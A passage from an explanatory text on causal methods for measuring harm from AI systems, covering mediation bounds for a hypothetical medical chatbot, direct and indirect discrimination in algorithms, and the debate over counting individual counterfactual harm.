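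If the researchers randomised only access, the range is far wider, from −3.6 to +79.6 points, because the chatbot might have changed whether up to 80% of users saw a doctor. Nobody knows how those users would have fared if they had used the chatbot without it changing whether they saw a doctor. If the researchers assume that the chatbot never leads anyone to see a doctor who otherwise wouldn't have, the range shrinks to −3.4 to +39.8. Most of the precision in the estimate of −1.4 therefore comes from assuming that visits and health have no unmeasured common causes, so that assumption is the one to examine first.

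Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that if the common causes are unmeasured and researchers randomise only access, the bounds for separable effects are the same as those for natural effects. The advantage of separable effects therefore comes from running the trial of the separate parts, not from splitting the system on paper.

Breum and colleagues also analyse a real trial, in which researchers randomly assigned infants at high risk of peanut allergy to eat peanuts or avoid them. Among 530 of the infants, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts developed the allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them, a difference of 11.8 percentage points. By the usual calculation, 6.6 of those points came from routes other than a change in the infants' antibodies. The randomisation supports the 11.8-point estimate but not the 6.6-point one, because anything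 that influenced both antibodies and allergy could have distorted the second. The 6.6-point estimate also depends on the idea of holding an infant's antibodies fixed, and it is unclear what that would mean, since there are several ways to do it.

Nabi and Benkeser show that the cross-world problem goes away if some characteristic recorded before the trial reveals what each person's mediator would be without the treatment. In the chatbot trial, having an existing appointment might work, if everybody with an appointment would keep it without the chatbot and nobody without an appointment would see a doctor. Researchers could check the first condition in the control group and the second in both groups. They would still have to account for anything that affects both whether chatbot users cancel and their outcomes. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such a characteristic exists in most cases, and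 in this example people who fall ill during the year would violate the second condition.

Bounds don't take into account how plausible each possibility is. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead checks how badly an assumption would have to fail to change her conclusion. For unmeasured common causes, she varies their assumed strength and recalculates the effects each time. Andrews and Didelez knew of no such technique for cases like the knee surgery gene. They simulated 327,680 versions of that example and found that, within the range they considered realistic, the usual estimate for a yes-or-no outcome was wrong by up to 4 percentage points, which could be almost 70% of the effect.

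An analyst can do a simple version of the calculation by hand for the chatbot. With the chatbot and no doctor, the average risk is 4%. The estimated direct benefit of 1.4 points would disappear if that risk were 7.5% for people who wouldn't see a doctor without the chatbot. Everyone else's risk would then have to be about 1.7% to keep the average at 4%. So the first group would have to be four and a half times as likely to come to harm as the second, even after the analyst had adjusted for age, existing illnesses and everything else on record. Doctors who know the patients can judge whether a difference that large is believable.

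## Direct and indirect discrimination by algorithms

Among researchers who study AI systems, those who study discrimination have most often separated direct from indirect effects. An algorithm that screens job applicants or approves loans might treat two groups differently because of race or gender itself, or because the groups differ in income, schooling or something else that the algorithm takes into account. The mathematics is the same as for the chatbot, but the cause is a person's race or gender, the mediators are characteristics such as income, and the outcome is the algorithm's decision.

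### Two legal tests

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to.

The test for disparate treatment concerns a direct effect. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled on the case of Cathy Carson, a white woman who claimed that Bethlehem Steel had fired her because of her race. According to the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the central question in such cases is whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had stayed the same. Keeping everything else the same excludes any effect of race that occurs through the employee's qualifications, work record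 or relations with colleagues.

The court gave the example of a company that keeps white workers who rank in the top half of its staff but keeps only those black workers who rank in the top quarter. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker with the same ranking would keep. This is discrimination even if the company later hires another black worker in his place.

The company said that Carson was a mediocre employee who didn't get along with her co-workers. She answered that a black co-worker was more to blame and should have been let go instead. The court ruled against her, holding that the question was whether race was the real reason for the company's decision, not whether the decision was sound.

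*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) uses *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a landmark case on disparate impact, to show what a study of direct effects alone would miss. Duke Power required a high-school diploma from employees who wanted to transfer within the company. Black and white employees with the same schooling had the same right to transfer, so race had no direct effect. But the rule shut out black employees who could do the work and lacked a diploma partly because of discrimination in schools. The U.S. Supreme Court looked beyond the direct effect and found the rule discriminatory, since a diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the jobs.

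A disparate impact case therefore starts from the difference in outcomes, however it arose. The employer can then defend a practice that contributes to the difference as a business necessity, for example by showing that a requirement is relevant to the job.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) translate both doctrines into causal diagrams. They start from an observed gap, such as the difference between men's and women's average pay. Unlike the difference between two randomised groups, this gap may include a part that gender doesn't cause. If the men in a company happen to be older than the women, and pay rises with age, the age difference adds to the pay gap. Plečko and Bareinboim call this part of the gap spurious.

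For women's pay compared with men's, the three parts are:

- **Direct:** how much more the women would earn if the employer treated them as men, but their education and jobs stayed as they are.
- **Indirect:** how much more they would earn on top of that if their education and jobs were also what they would have been for men.
- **Spurious:** the difference that remains between their pay in that case and the pay of the actual men.

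The indirect part here includes any interaction between the routes. Since the interaction could equally go into the direct part, Plečko and Bareinboim average the two versions.

In 2018 census data on US government employees, men earned $14,000 a year more than women. The direct part of this gap was $9,980 (±$1,049). The indirect part, through family status, education and work, was $5,126 (±$778), and the spurious part, through age, race and nationality, was −$1,675 (±$955). Any effect through job characteristics missing from the data would count as direct.

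Plečko and Bareinboim then use business necessity to decide which parts of the gap are acceptable. At a minimum, the direct effect has to be zero. In the strictest case, no route is acceptable and the whole gap has to disappear. Most cases fall in between. A well-known analysis of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, found a 14% difference in admission rates in favour of men. Men and women had applied to different departments, and some departments were harder to get into. The university may not consider gender when it decides on an application, but it may be acceptable for departments to have different admission rates.

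Even when an indirect effect runs through an acceptable route, a court might limit its size. In an invented case, men sue a company because their pay fell after it let an AI system set salaries. The court forbids any direct effect of gender but allows the system to consider qualifications. It also requires the indirect effect through qualifications to be the same size as in the old salaries, so the company can't use qualifications to create a new pay gap or remove an old one.

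This reasoning also connects two popular definitions of algorithmic fairness that are incompatible whenever outcomes differ between groups. Demographic parity requires the algorithm's predictions to be unrelated to group membership. Predictive parity requires people with the same prediction to have the same actual outcomes on average, regardless of group. Plečko and Bareinboim show that demographic parity fits a case in which no route is a business necessity, and predictive parity fits a case in which every route is.

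### Pulse oximeters and ventilation

A pulse oximeter estimates a patient's blood oxygen without drawing blood. It tends to read too high for patients with dark skin, so doctors may miss a dangerous lack of oxygen. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this affects who receives invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. The device isn't an AI system, but a biased reading would cause the same problem for an algorithm that used it.

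The researchers analysed 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from one hospital in Boston. They compared Black patients' expected treatment with what it would have been with the oxygen measurements of otherwise similar white patients. They left everything else unchanged, including the Black patients' laboratory results, their other vital signs and the doctors' direct response to race.

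| Effect through the oxygen measurements | US hospitals | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
| Length of first ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

The measurements had little effect on whether doctors ventilated Black patients, but they were associated with longer ventilation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may rely on other information when deciding whether to start ventilation. Leaving out the other mediators, as some earlier research had done, could exaggerate the disparity or reverse its direction.

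These figures don't isolate the device's error. The researchers treated the oximeter reading, the true oxygen level from a blood test and the difference between them as one group of mediators, so a real difference in patients' oxygen levels would count as part of the effect. The study also included only patients who got the blood test, so their doctors could notice a wrong reading. The error could matter more for patients who didn't get the test.

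The reported precision is doubtful too. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.4 hours in Boston is 6.9 to 7.9, which is very narrow for a few thousand patients whose time on a ventilator varies widely. The interval may describe the uncertainty in the average of the researchers' 500 resamplings, which would be much smaller than the uncertainty about the effect itself.

### Mortgage denials in New York

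In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) applied a similar method to 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State in 2022. Lenders turned down 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. After adjusting for the neighbourhood's income level and racial composition, Rajamanickam estimated a gap of 7.9 percentage points and divided it using interventional effects, which compare groups as if their finances had been assigned at random.

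| Part of the gap | Percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect, through applicants' finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

The largest indirect route was the debt-to-income ratio (2.4 points), followed by credit score (1.6), income (1.4) and the size of the loan relative to the property's value (0.7). If these estimates are right, about three-quarters of the gap would remain even after lenders stopped treating Black and white applicants with the same finances differently. The distinction also matters for a lender's defence. Rajamanickam notes that a lender can defend an indirect effect as a business necessity if there is no less discriminatory alternative, but has no such defence for disparate treatment.

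There are good reasons not to trust the split. The public data don't include credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate on approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for denying the others. For denied applicants, this mediator is therefore inferred partly from the decision it is supposed to explain. The calculation also treats applicants with the same recorded finances as comparable. Rajamanickam says the method allows for unmeasured causes of both finances and denials, such as inherited wealth, but the proof replaces the effect of finances with their observed association with denials. That step is valid only if no such causes remain. Frailty created the same problem in the chatbot trial. The direct figure therefore isn't the guaranteed lower bound on discrimination that Rajamanickam claims.

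The decisions also came from many lenders, and the data don't show which of them used an algorithm. The study describes a market in which AI is common, but it doesn't test any one AI system.

### How a threshold enlarges a gap

Most algorithms first calculate a score and then turn it into a decision by applying a threshold. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, show that the threshold can greatly widen a small gap between groups. Suppose a company used to hire 49 of every 100 women who applied and 51 of every 100 men. An algorithm that uses only an applicant's gender and predicts as accurately as possible gives each woman a score of 49% and each man a score of 51%. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 50%, it hires all of the men and none of the women. Of this 100-point gap, 2 points come from the earlier decisions and 98 from the threshold.

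A threshold can also shrink the total gap while increasing the part that comes through one route. Suppose that 50% of women and 60% of men have a doctorate, and that the score is 10%, plus 60 points for a doctorate and 5 points for being a man. The average score is 40% for women and 51% for men, a gap of 11 points. Five of those points are direct and six come through the doctorate. With a threshold of 50%, the company hires everyone who has a doctorate and nobody else. The direct effect disappears and the effect through the doctorate rises from 6 points to 10, so the total gap falls from 11 points to 10.

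The usual idea of business necessity doesn't settle whether a company that may consider doctorates may also enlarge the gap they produce. Plecko and Bareinboim propose two standards. Under weak business necessity, an algorithm may reproduce the difference that already exists along a route, but the threshold may not add to it. Under strong business necessity, the threshold may add to the difference too.

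The researchers tried the method on real data about COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend. Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the algorithm's score, but not on whether people reoffended. This is more informative about the algorithm than a racial gap in scores alone, because it compares the score with the outcome it was supposed to predict. However, the effect on the score might have come through information that the company used but the researchers didn't have.

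Using intensive-care data from Boston, Plecko and Bareinboim considered a hypothetical policy of keeping the half of patients with the highest predicted risk in the most acute unit. The direct effect of race lowered Black patients' chance of a place there, while differences in health and background raised it.

### Can anyone change a person's race?

A health service can give a patient the chatbot or withhold it, but nobody can change an applicant's race. It is also unclear what should stay the same in a hypothetical change of race. Neighbourhood, schooling and family history may be part of what race means in a society, so the idea of changing an applicant's race and nothing else may not be clear.

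One reply is to change something that signals race instead. *What's in a Name?* (2024) audits language models by varying the name of the person in the prompt. The paper acknowledges that this measures the effect of the name, not of race, so it doesn't directly test for disparate treatment. A name might also suggest a person's class or age. The result is still useful to anyone deciding whether to use the model, because people with the disfavoured names get worse treatment whatever the names suggest.

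This reply works for the direct effect, which an auditor can test by changing the name on a form. It doesn't work for the total effect, because she can't change the applicant's decades of schooling and work. Estimates of the indirect effect of race are easier to defend as descriptions of, for example, how much smaller the gap would be if Black and white applicants had similar finances.

### Mediators that carry earlier discrimination

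Holding mediators fixed can also hide discrimination, because an applicant's work experience or credit score may itself be the result of unfair treatment. Bohren and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment with real hiring managers, who rated three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs:

- Set A had distinctively white names and the work experience typical of white applicants.
- Set B had distinctively Black names and the same work experience as set A.
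- Set C had distinctively Black names and less work experience, in line with an earlier study in which employers had turned down equally qualified Black applicants more often.

The direct effect of the name, measured by the difference between A and B, was small and not statistically significant. But the managers rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A, even though the researchers had told them that earlier employers had discriminated against Black applicants. Nearly all of that gap came from the work experience those employers had denied to Black applicants. An ordinary audit, which compares only A with B, would have found almost no difference.

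*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) reports that discrimination is greater against inexperienced workers, which makes it harder for them to get the experience that later employers reward. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) argues that audits usually examine one job search or credit application, and so miss disadvantages that build up over a lifetime.

Bohren and colleagues solve this problem by stating what makes two people equally qualified before comparing them. In *Griggs*, the relevant qualification was the ability to do the job, not the diploma. For a loan, it might be the ability to repay. Comparing applicants with equal ability to repay is better than comparing those with equal credit scores, but it is harder, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

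### Who decides which routes are acceptable?

A causal diagram doesn't show whether a route is acceptable. Two people could agree that race affects mortgage denials through credit scores but disagree about whether a lender may use the scores. *Fair Enough?* (2023) therefore recommends discussing the role of each variable before calculating any measure of fairness.

The choice of diagram can matter as much as the choice of acceptable routes. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) built a tool that automates Plečko and Bareinboim's method and has a language model write up the results. They tried it twice on the same census data to measure how much more likely women were than men to have a low income.

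| | First diagram | Second diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Background variables | Education | Relationship status, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Observed gap | About 19 points | About 17 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | About −0.5 points |

With the first diagram, the direct effect of gender accounts for most of the gap. With the second, Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial discrimination and that the gap comes mainly from relationship status. But relationship status is a poor background variable, because gender can influence it and the categories "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's gender. Adjusting for it removes much of the difference the analysis is meant to explain. The first diagram is also questionable, since gender can influence education. A reader who received only the automatic report might not realise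 how much the result depended on the choice of diagram.

Defenders of causal fairness analysis reply that every measure of fairness depends on such judgements, and that a diagram at least makes them visible. A company that reports equal average scores has also taken a position on which differences matter, without saying so. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the company should decide which routes are acceptable, since an employer has an interest in calling a route necessary. In *Griggs*, a court decided this using evidence about whether the diploma requirement was related to the work.

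### What carries over to other harms

An assessor of the medical chatbot can borrow two of these practices by separating harm the system inherits from harm it adds, and by looking for thresholds. If the chatbot tells users to see a doctor only when their estimated risk passes a fixed level, a small error in the estimate can reverse the advice.

The numbers themselves don't carry over, because these studies measure the effect of a person's race or gender, not the effect of the system. Suppose that a bank's loan officers turn down 10% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and the bank is considering two algorithms to replace them:

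| | White applicants denied | Black applicants denied | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Algorithm A | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Algorithm B | 4% | 10% | 6 |

Algorithm A has no gap, but it denies more people in both groups than the loan officers do. Algorithm B has a gap, but Black applicants are half as likely to be denied as they were under the loan officers. To find how adopting an algorithm affects Black applicants, the bank has to compare their outcomes with and without it. The effect on inequality is the change in the gap when the algorithm is adopted. Even a detailed analysis of algorithm B alone can't establish either effect.

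Business necessity is also a poor guide to harms other than discrimination. It can justify a difference in an employer's decisions that comes from a relevant qualification, but users harmed by a chatbot are still harmed even if there was a good reason for its design.

With a hiring algorithm, unlike with the chatbot, the direct effect is also easier to measure than the total effect. An auditor can measure the direct effect of race or gender by changing one entry on a form, but no experiment can measure the total effect.

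## Harms that cancel out in the average

Comparing groups can reveal a harm only if the people who suffer it share a recorded characteristic, such as race. If they don't, other people's gains can offset their losses in the average and hide the harm.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. With both treatments 80% of patients survive, so the treatments look the same in a trial that counts only survivors.

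The difference appears when we ask what would have happened to the same patients without treatment. Out of 100 patients:

| | Survive either way | Survive only with treatment | Die only with treatment | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Treatment 2 kills 20 patients. If they had the same 50% chance of surviving without treatment as everyone else, the disease would have killed 10 of them anyway.

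Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. To capture that preference, they turn the comparison of a person's actual and alternative wellbeing into a formula. For a person whose actual outcome is y:

harm = Σ P(y′) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))

Here U measures how well off an outcome leaves her, and y′ is an outcome she might have had under a default action, such as no treatment. P(y′) is the probability of that outcome given everything known about her, including what actually happened. Because of the maximum, only alternatives better than the actual outcome count. Swapping the two U terms gives the formula for benefit.

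Let survival score 1 and death 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving without it, so the harm to her is 0.5. Since 20% of patients who receive treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would certainly have died without it, so its expected harm is zero.

Richens and colleagues then prove that:

expected gain over the default = expected benefit − expected harm

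Each person's gain or loss is either all benefit or all harm, so the average gain equals the average benefit minus the average harm. The gain is 30 − 0 = 30 percentage points for treatment 1 and 40 − 10 = 30 for treatment 2. Anyone who looks only at the average gain will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

To avoid this, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the ordinary score, where λ represents how much the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ.

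Penalising harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variable returns shrinks or cancels the investment and never makes the $10 trade, because it treats variation caused by the market as if it had caused that variation itself. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces the expected return, and makes the $10 trade if the penalty is large enough.

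Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that relieves symptoms most on average, a lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and the average relief by only 2%. Trials can test the 2% figure because it comes from averages. The 90% figure also depends on the model's assumption about how the same patient would have fared without the drug, which trials can't test.

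### The fraction harmed

A simpler measure is the fraction harmed, the share of people who are worse off with the system than they would have been without it. For treatment 2, it is 10%. When the outcome is yes or no, as here, the fraction harmed equals the expected harm. For other outcomes, it ignores the size of the harm, so a slight headache counts as much as a death.

Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, divide this measure by route. In the notation of mediation analysis, where Y(1, M(0)) is a user's outcome with the chatbot and the doctor visits she would have made without it, the three versions are:

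- **Total:** the share of people for whom Y(1, M(1)) is worse than Y(0, M(0)).
- **Direct:** the share for whom Y(1, M(0)) is worse than Y(0, M(0)).
- **Indirect:** the share for whom Y(1, M(1)) is worse than Y(1, M(0)).

Yan and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. Applied to the chatbot, it looks like this:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot, but visits as before | Chatbot, with visits as they now are |
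|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Well | Ill | Well |
| Group 2 | Ill | Well | Ill |

The chatbot's advice harms everyone in group 1, but the change in their visits offsets the harm. In group 2, the advice helps, but the change in visits cancels the benefit. Nobody ends up worse off than they would have been without the chatbot, so the total fraction harmed is zero, even though the direct and indirect fractions are both 50%.

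The average direct and indirect effects are also zero, so an ordinary mediation analysis would show no effect. But a developer who restored everyone's old visits would make group 1 ill and group 2 well.

The fractions don't add up because they count losses but not gains. Averages include both, so a loss at the first step and an equal gain at the second cancel, and the average effects of the two steps always sum to the total effect. The total fraction can't exceed the sum of the other two, since nobody ends up worse off unless at least one step made them worse off, but it can be much smaller. In a simulation by Yan and colleagues, the average effect was positive by both routes and overall, but the direct route harmed 41% of people, the indirect route 22%, and the two together 22%.

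The direct and indirect probabilities do add up for a narrower question. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) considers people who have already had both a bad intermediate event and a bad outcome, such as chatbot users who skipped the doctor and came to harm. Some of these users would have been fine without the chatbot. Among them, the harm was indirect for those who would also have been fine with the chatbot if they had seen the doctor as they would have without it, and direct for those who would have come to harm even then. Each person belongs to only one of these two groups, so the two probabilities sum to the total probability that a user would have been fine without the chatbot.

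To calculate them, Rubinstein and colleagues have to assume that the exposure never prevents the outcome. That may be reasonable for a toxic chemical, but not for a chatbot that gives good advice. Under the same assumption, the chance that the exposure caused an injured person's outcome is 1 minus the ratio of the risk without the exposure to the risk with it. In the chatbot example, the risk is 3.6% without the chatbot and 3.4% with it, which gives 1 − 3.6/3.4, or about −6%. A probability can't be negative, so the chatbot must have prevented harm to some people.

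### Why a perfect trial can't give the fraction harmed

As with the natural direct effect, the obstacle is that no trial can observe the same person with and without the system at the same time. Testing each person under both conditions in turn works only if the first leaves no lasting effect, so it can't be used when the harm is a missed tumour.

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) gives the example of a website with two versions, each of which gets clicks from half the users who see it. Switching versions might change nobody's behavior, or it might make the half who clicked stop and the other half start. Kallus proves that even unlimited data can't determine the fraction of people harmed, except in the unusual case where, for practically every kind of person, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options.

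The data do set limits, however. In the chatbot example, 360 of every 10,000 people suffer serious harm without the chatbot and 340 with it. Both columns below fit those figures:

| | Fewest people harmed by the chatbot | Most people harmed by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suffer harm either way | 340 | 0 |
| Suffer harm only with the chatbot | 0 | 340 |
| Suffer harm only without it | 20 | 360 |
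| Suffer no harm either way | 9,640 | 9,300 |

The fraction harmed is therefore somewhere between 0 and 3.4%. In general:

lowest possible fraction = the larger of 0 and (risk with − risk without)

highest possible fraction = the smaller of (risk with) and (1 − risk without)

A range of 0 to 3.4% means that the chatbot may have caused none of the 340 cases or all of them. The range sounds narrow only because serious harm is rare.

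The comparison of the two treatments relies on knowing how they work. With only the survival rates, the same formulas imply that each treatment could kill anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived.

### Narrowing the range

Kallus narrows the range by calculating it separately for each kind of person and then averaging. Suppose half the users are under 50, and the chatbot raises their risk from 1.2% to 2.0% but lowers the older half's risk from 6.0% to 4.8%. The overall risks are still 3.6% and 3.4%. But at least 0.8% of the younger users must have come to harm because of the chatbot, which is 0.4% of all users. The range is now 0.4% to 3.4%.

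Accounting for age raised the bottom of the range but left the top unchanged. To lower the top, researchers need to know who would have come to harm anyway. Suppose that a test before the trial identifies 300 people in every 10,000 who are certain to suffer serious harm without the chatbot, and 240 of them still do with it. The chatbot can't have harmed any of these 300. Among everyone else, there are 60 cases without the chatbot and 100 with it, so it harmed between 40 and 100 people, which narrows the range to between 0.4% and 1.0%. Few tests predict illness that well, so the top of the range will usually be hard to lower for rare harms.

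Kallus also shows that if a service gives each kind of person whichever option is better for them on average, the lower limit is always zero. In that case, the data can never prove that the policy harms anyone, but they can rarely rule it out either.

A very narrow range for the share of people harmed is suspect. Yan and colleagues analysed an experiment that offered low-income families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that the vouchers improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the vouchers worsened the mental health of between 34% and 48% of adults, and conclude that at least 27% were worse off by routes other than neighbourhood poverty. But a range from this method can't be narrower than the average overlap between outcomes with and without the voucher among people with the same recorded characteristics. A range of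 about 14 points would mean that these outcomes hardly overlap, which is implausible for a housing voucher. A simpler estimator gave a range of 13% to 64%.

### What the design of a system can reveal

Knowing how a system restricts its users can narrow the range further. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives an expert a short list of possible answers and requires her to choose from it. The list can raise her average accuracy, but it causes harm when it leaves out the right answer and she would have chosen that answer on her own.

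Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly, and the list would omit the right answer in 6 of those 80. If a shorter list never makes her miss a right answer that is still on it, the software harms exactly 6 cases. Researchers can calculate this number before anyone uses the software, but they can't test the assumption behind it.

A weaker assumption, which an experiment can test, is that shorter lists containing the right answer don't lower experts' average success on any kind of case. The software might then harm some cases in which the right answer is on the list, but no more of them than it helps. If the list contains the right answer in 15 of the 20 cases she gets wrong alone, the software can help at most 15, so it harms between 6 and 21 cases in total. In tests with data from real people, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm,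 so the settings with the best average accuracy were not always the least harmful.

### Simulators that agree on every prediction

Data on a mediator can also help, as *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) shows for patient world models. These programs simulate how patients' health would develop under different treatments, and researchers use them to simulate clinical trials. A common way to validate one is to check that its predictions match the data or another simulator.

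In Qi and Xiong's example, a patient receives treatment A or B, moves into one of three intermediate health states, and then gets the same further care whichever treatment came first. Under both treatments, the three states are equally likely, and each leads to a bad outcome half the time. Two simulators can both fit this description and still give different numbers of patients who would do badly with A but well with B.

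In one simulator, each patient might reach the same state, and so have the same outcome, under either treatment. Choosing A over B then harms nobody. In the other, A always puts the patient in a different state from B: state 1 instead of 2, 2 instead of 3, or 3 instead of 1. Suppose these three substitutions are equally common, and every patient would do well in at least one state and badly in at least one. For each patient, exactly one of the three substitutions would replace a good outcome with a bad one, so A harms one third of patients. Comparing the simulators' predictions would not reveal this difference.

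One third is also the highest fraction possible in this example. Without data on the intermediate states, an analyst would know only that half the patients do badly under each treatment, so the limit would be one half. The data lower the limit to one third, provided that the first treatment affects the outcome only through the intermediate state and that whatever determines a patient's state is independent of how she responds afterwards.

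Qi and Xiong calculate what happens when these conditions fail:

highest possible fraction = the smaller of 1/2 and 1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2

Here ρ limits the dependence between the two stages, and δ limits how often a patient in a given state would respond differently because of the first treatment. If both are 0.05, the highest fraction rises from 33% to 38%. Once ρ and δ sum to one third, the mediator data add nothing. Analysts generally have to choose these limits by judgement, because observational data don't determine them. The chatbot's advice affects health directly, so an analyst couldn't assume δ is small.

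Using the intermediate states may bring only modest practical gains, even when the conditions hold. In Qi and Xiong's simulations with 500 observations, methods that ignored these states gave narrower ranges in all six settings, because estimating the extra quantities added uncertainty. With 50,000 observations, using the states gave narrower ranges in five of the six. Qi and Xiong also examined two public simulators. In one, the two stages were almost independent. In the other, modelling a patient's responses to all the states together gave no tighter limit than considering the states two at a time.

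### The case for deciding on averages

Some statisticians think that decisions shouldn't depend on the fraction harmed. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the use of unobservable pairs of outcomes "dangerously misguided". They would give each patient the treatment with the higher chance of recovery for people like her. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. The treatment may prevent the recovery of anywhere from 0 to 21% of patients, but treating everyone still leads to more recoveries than any other policy based on the same information.

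Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that giving harm extra weight will in general lead to more deaths. Suppose that treatment 2 improves and now cures 85% of patients, killing the other 15%. Half of those killed would have lived without treatment, so the expected harm is 7.5%. With λ = 1, treatment 2 scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, less than treatment 1's 0.8. A health service that follows this score will choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred will die than with treatment 2.

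Sarvet and Stensrud add that a patient almost never learns which kind she was, so nobody can check by observation whether such a policy achieved its aim. Under their alternative definition, a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected wellbeing among people with the same relevant characteristics, and a trial can measure this. They don't endorse either approach outright.

Giving extra weight to harm can also lead to absurd choices. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) imagine a choice between a gun that fires with probability 1/6 and one that fires with probability 1/7. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance of killing one who would have lived. If a death caused counts twice as much as a death prevented, the switch scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this weighting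 the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with two snakebite antidotes. One fails in people with a certain genetic condition, a sixth of the population, and the other fails in people with an unrelated condition, a seventh of the population. The probabilities are the same as with the guns, where only chance determines who dies. But switching antidotes would kill particular people who would otherwise have lived, so reluctance to switch is at least understandable.

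A chatbot can resemble either case. If it always misreads the symptoms of people with a certain disease, those people are like the snakebite patients. If it gives the same user good advice on one attempt and bad advice on the next, she is closer to the player with the gun, and her risk matters more than which answer she got.

A further objection concerns consistency. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025), Sawant and Stensrud compare three invented options for tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

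| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics help at least as many people as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds of patients compared with no treatment. A doctor who always switches when the new option helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, the option that does worst compared with no treatment. All three options have an average rank of 3.5, so a doctor who chose by average rank would have no reason to switch.

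### The case for counting individual harm

The circle in the tuberculosis example arises because the baseline changes with each comparison. If the doctor compares both drugs with no treatment and penalises harm using Richens and colleagues' formula, each option gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the baseline fixed, but not to ignore harm.

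Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the approach more generally. They prove that preferences of this kind satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the axioms are applied to everything that would have happened under each option, not just to what did happen. They also reuse the Russian roulette numbers in a case where the result looks reasonable, in which a judge can release a defendant without bail or demand cash bail. Without bail, 5/6 of defendants avoid rearrest, and with it 6/7 do. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might release them all without bail.

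The example is less decisive than the proof, because a judge could reach the same decision from average outcomes alone by giving bail itself a negative value. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary score that does this can also favour the option with the lower success rate. The proof answers the objection that such preferences are incoherent, but coherent preferences can still be bad, as the case of the player who keeps the more dangerous gun shows.

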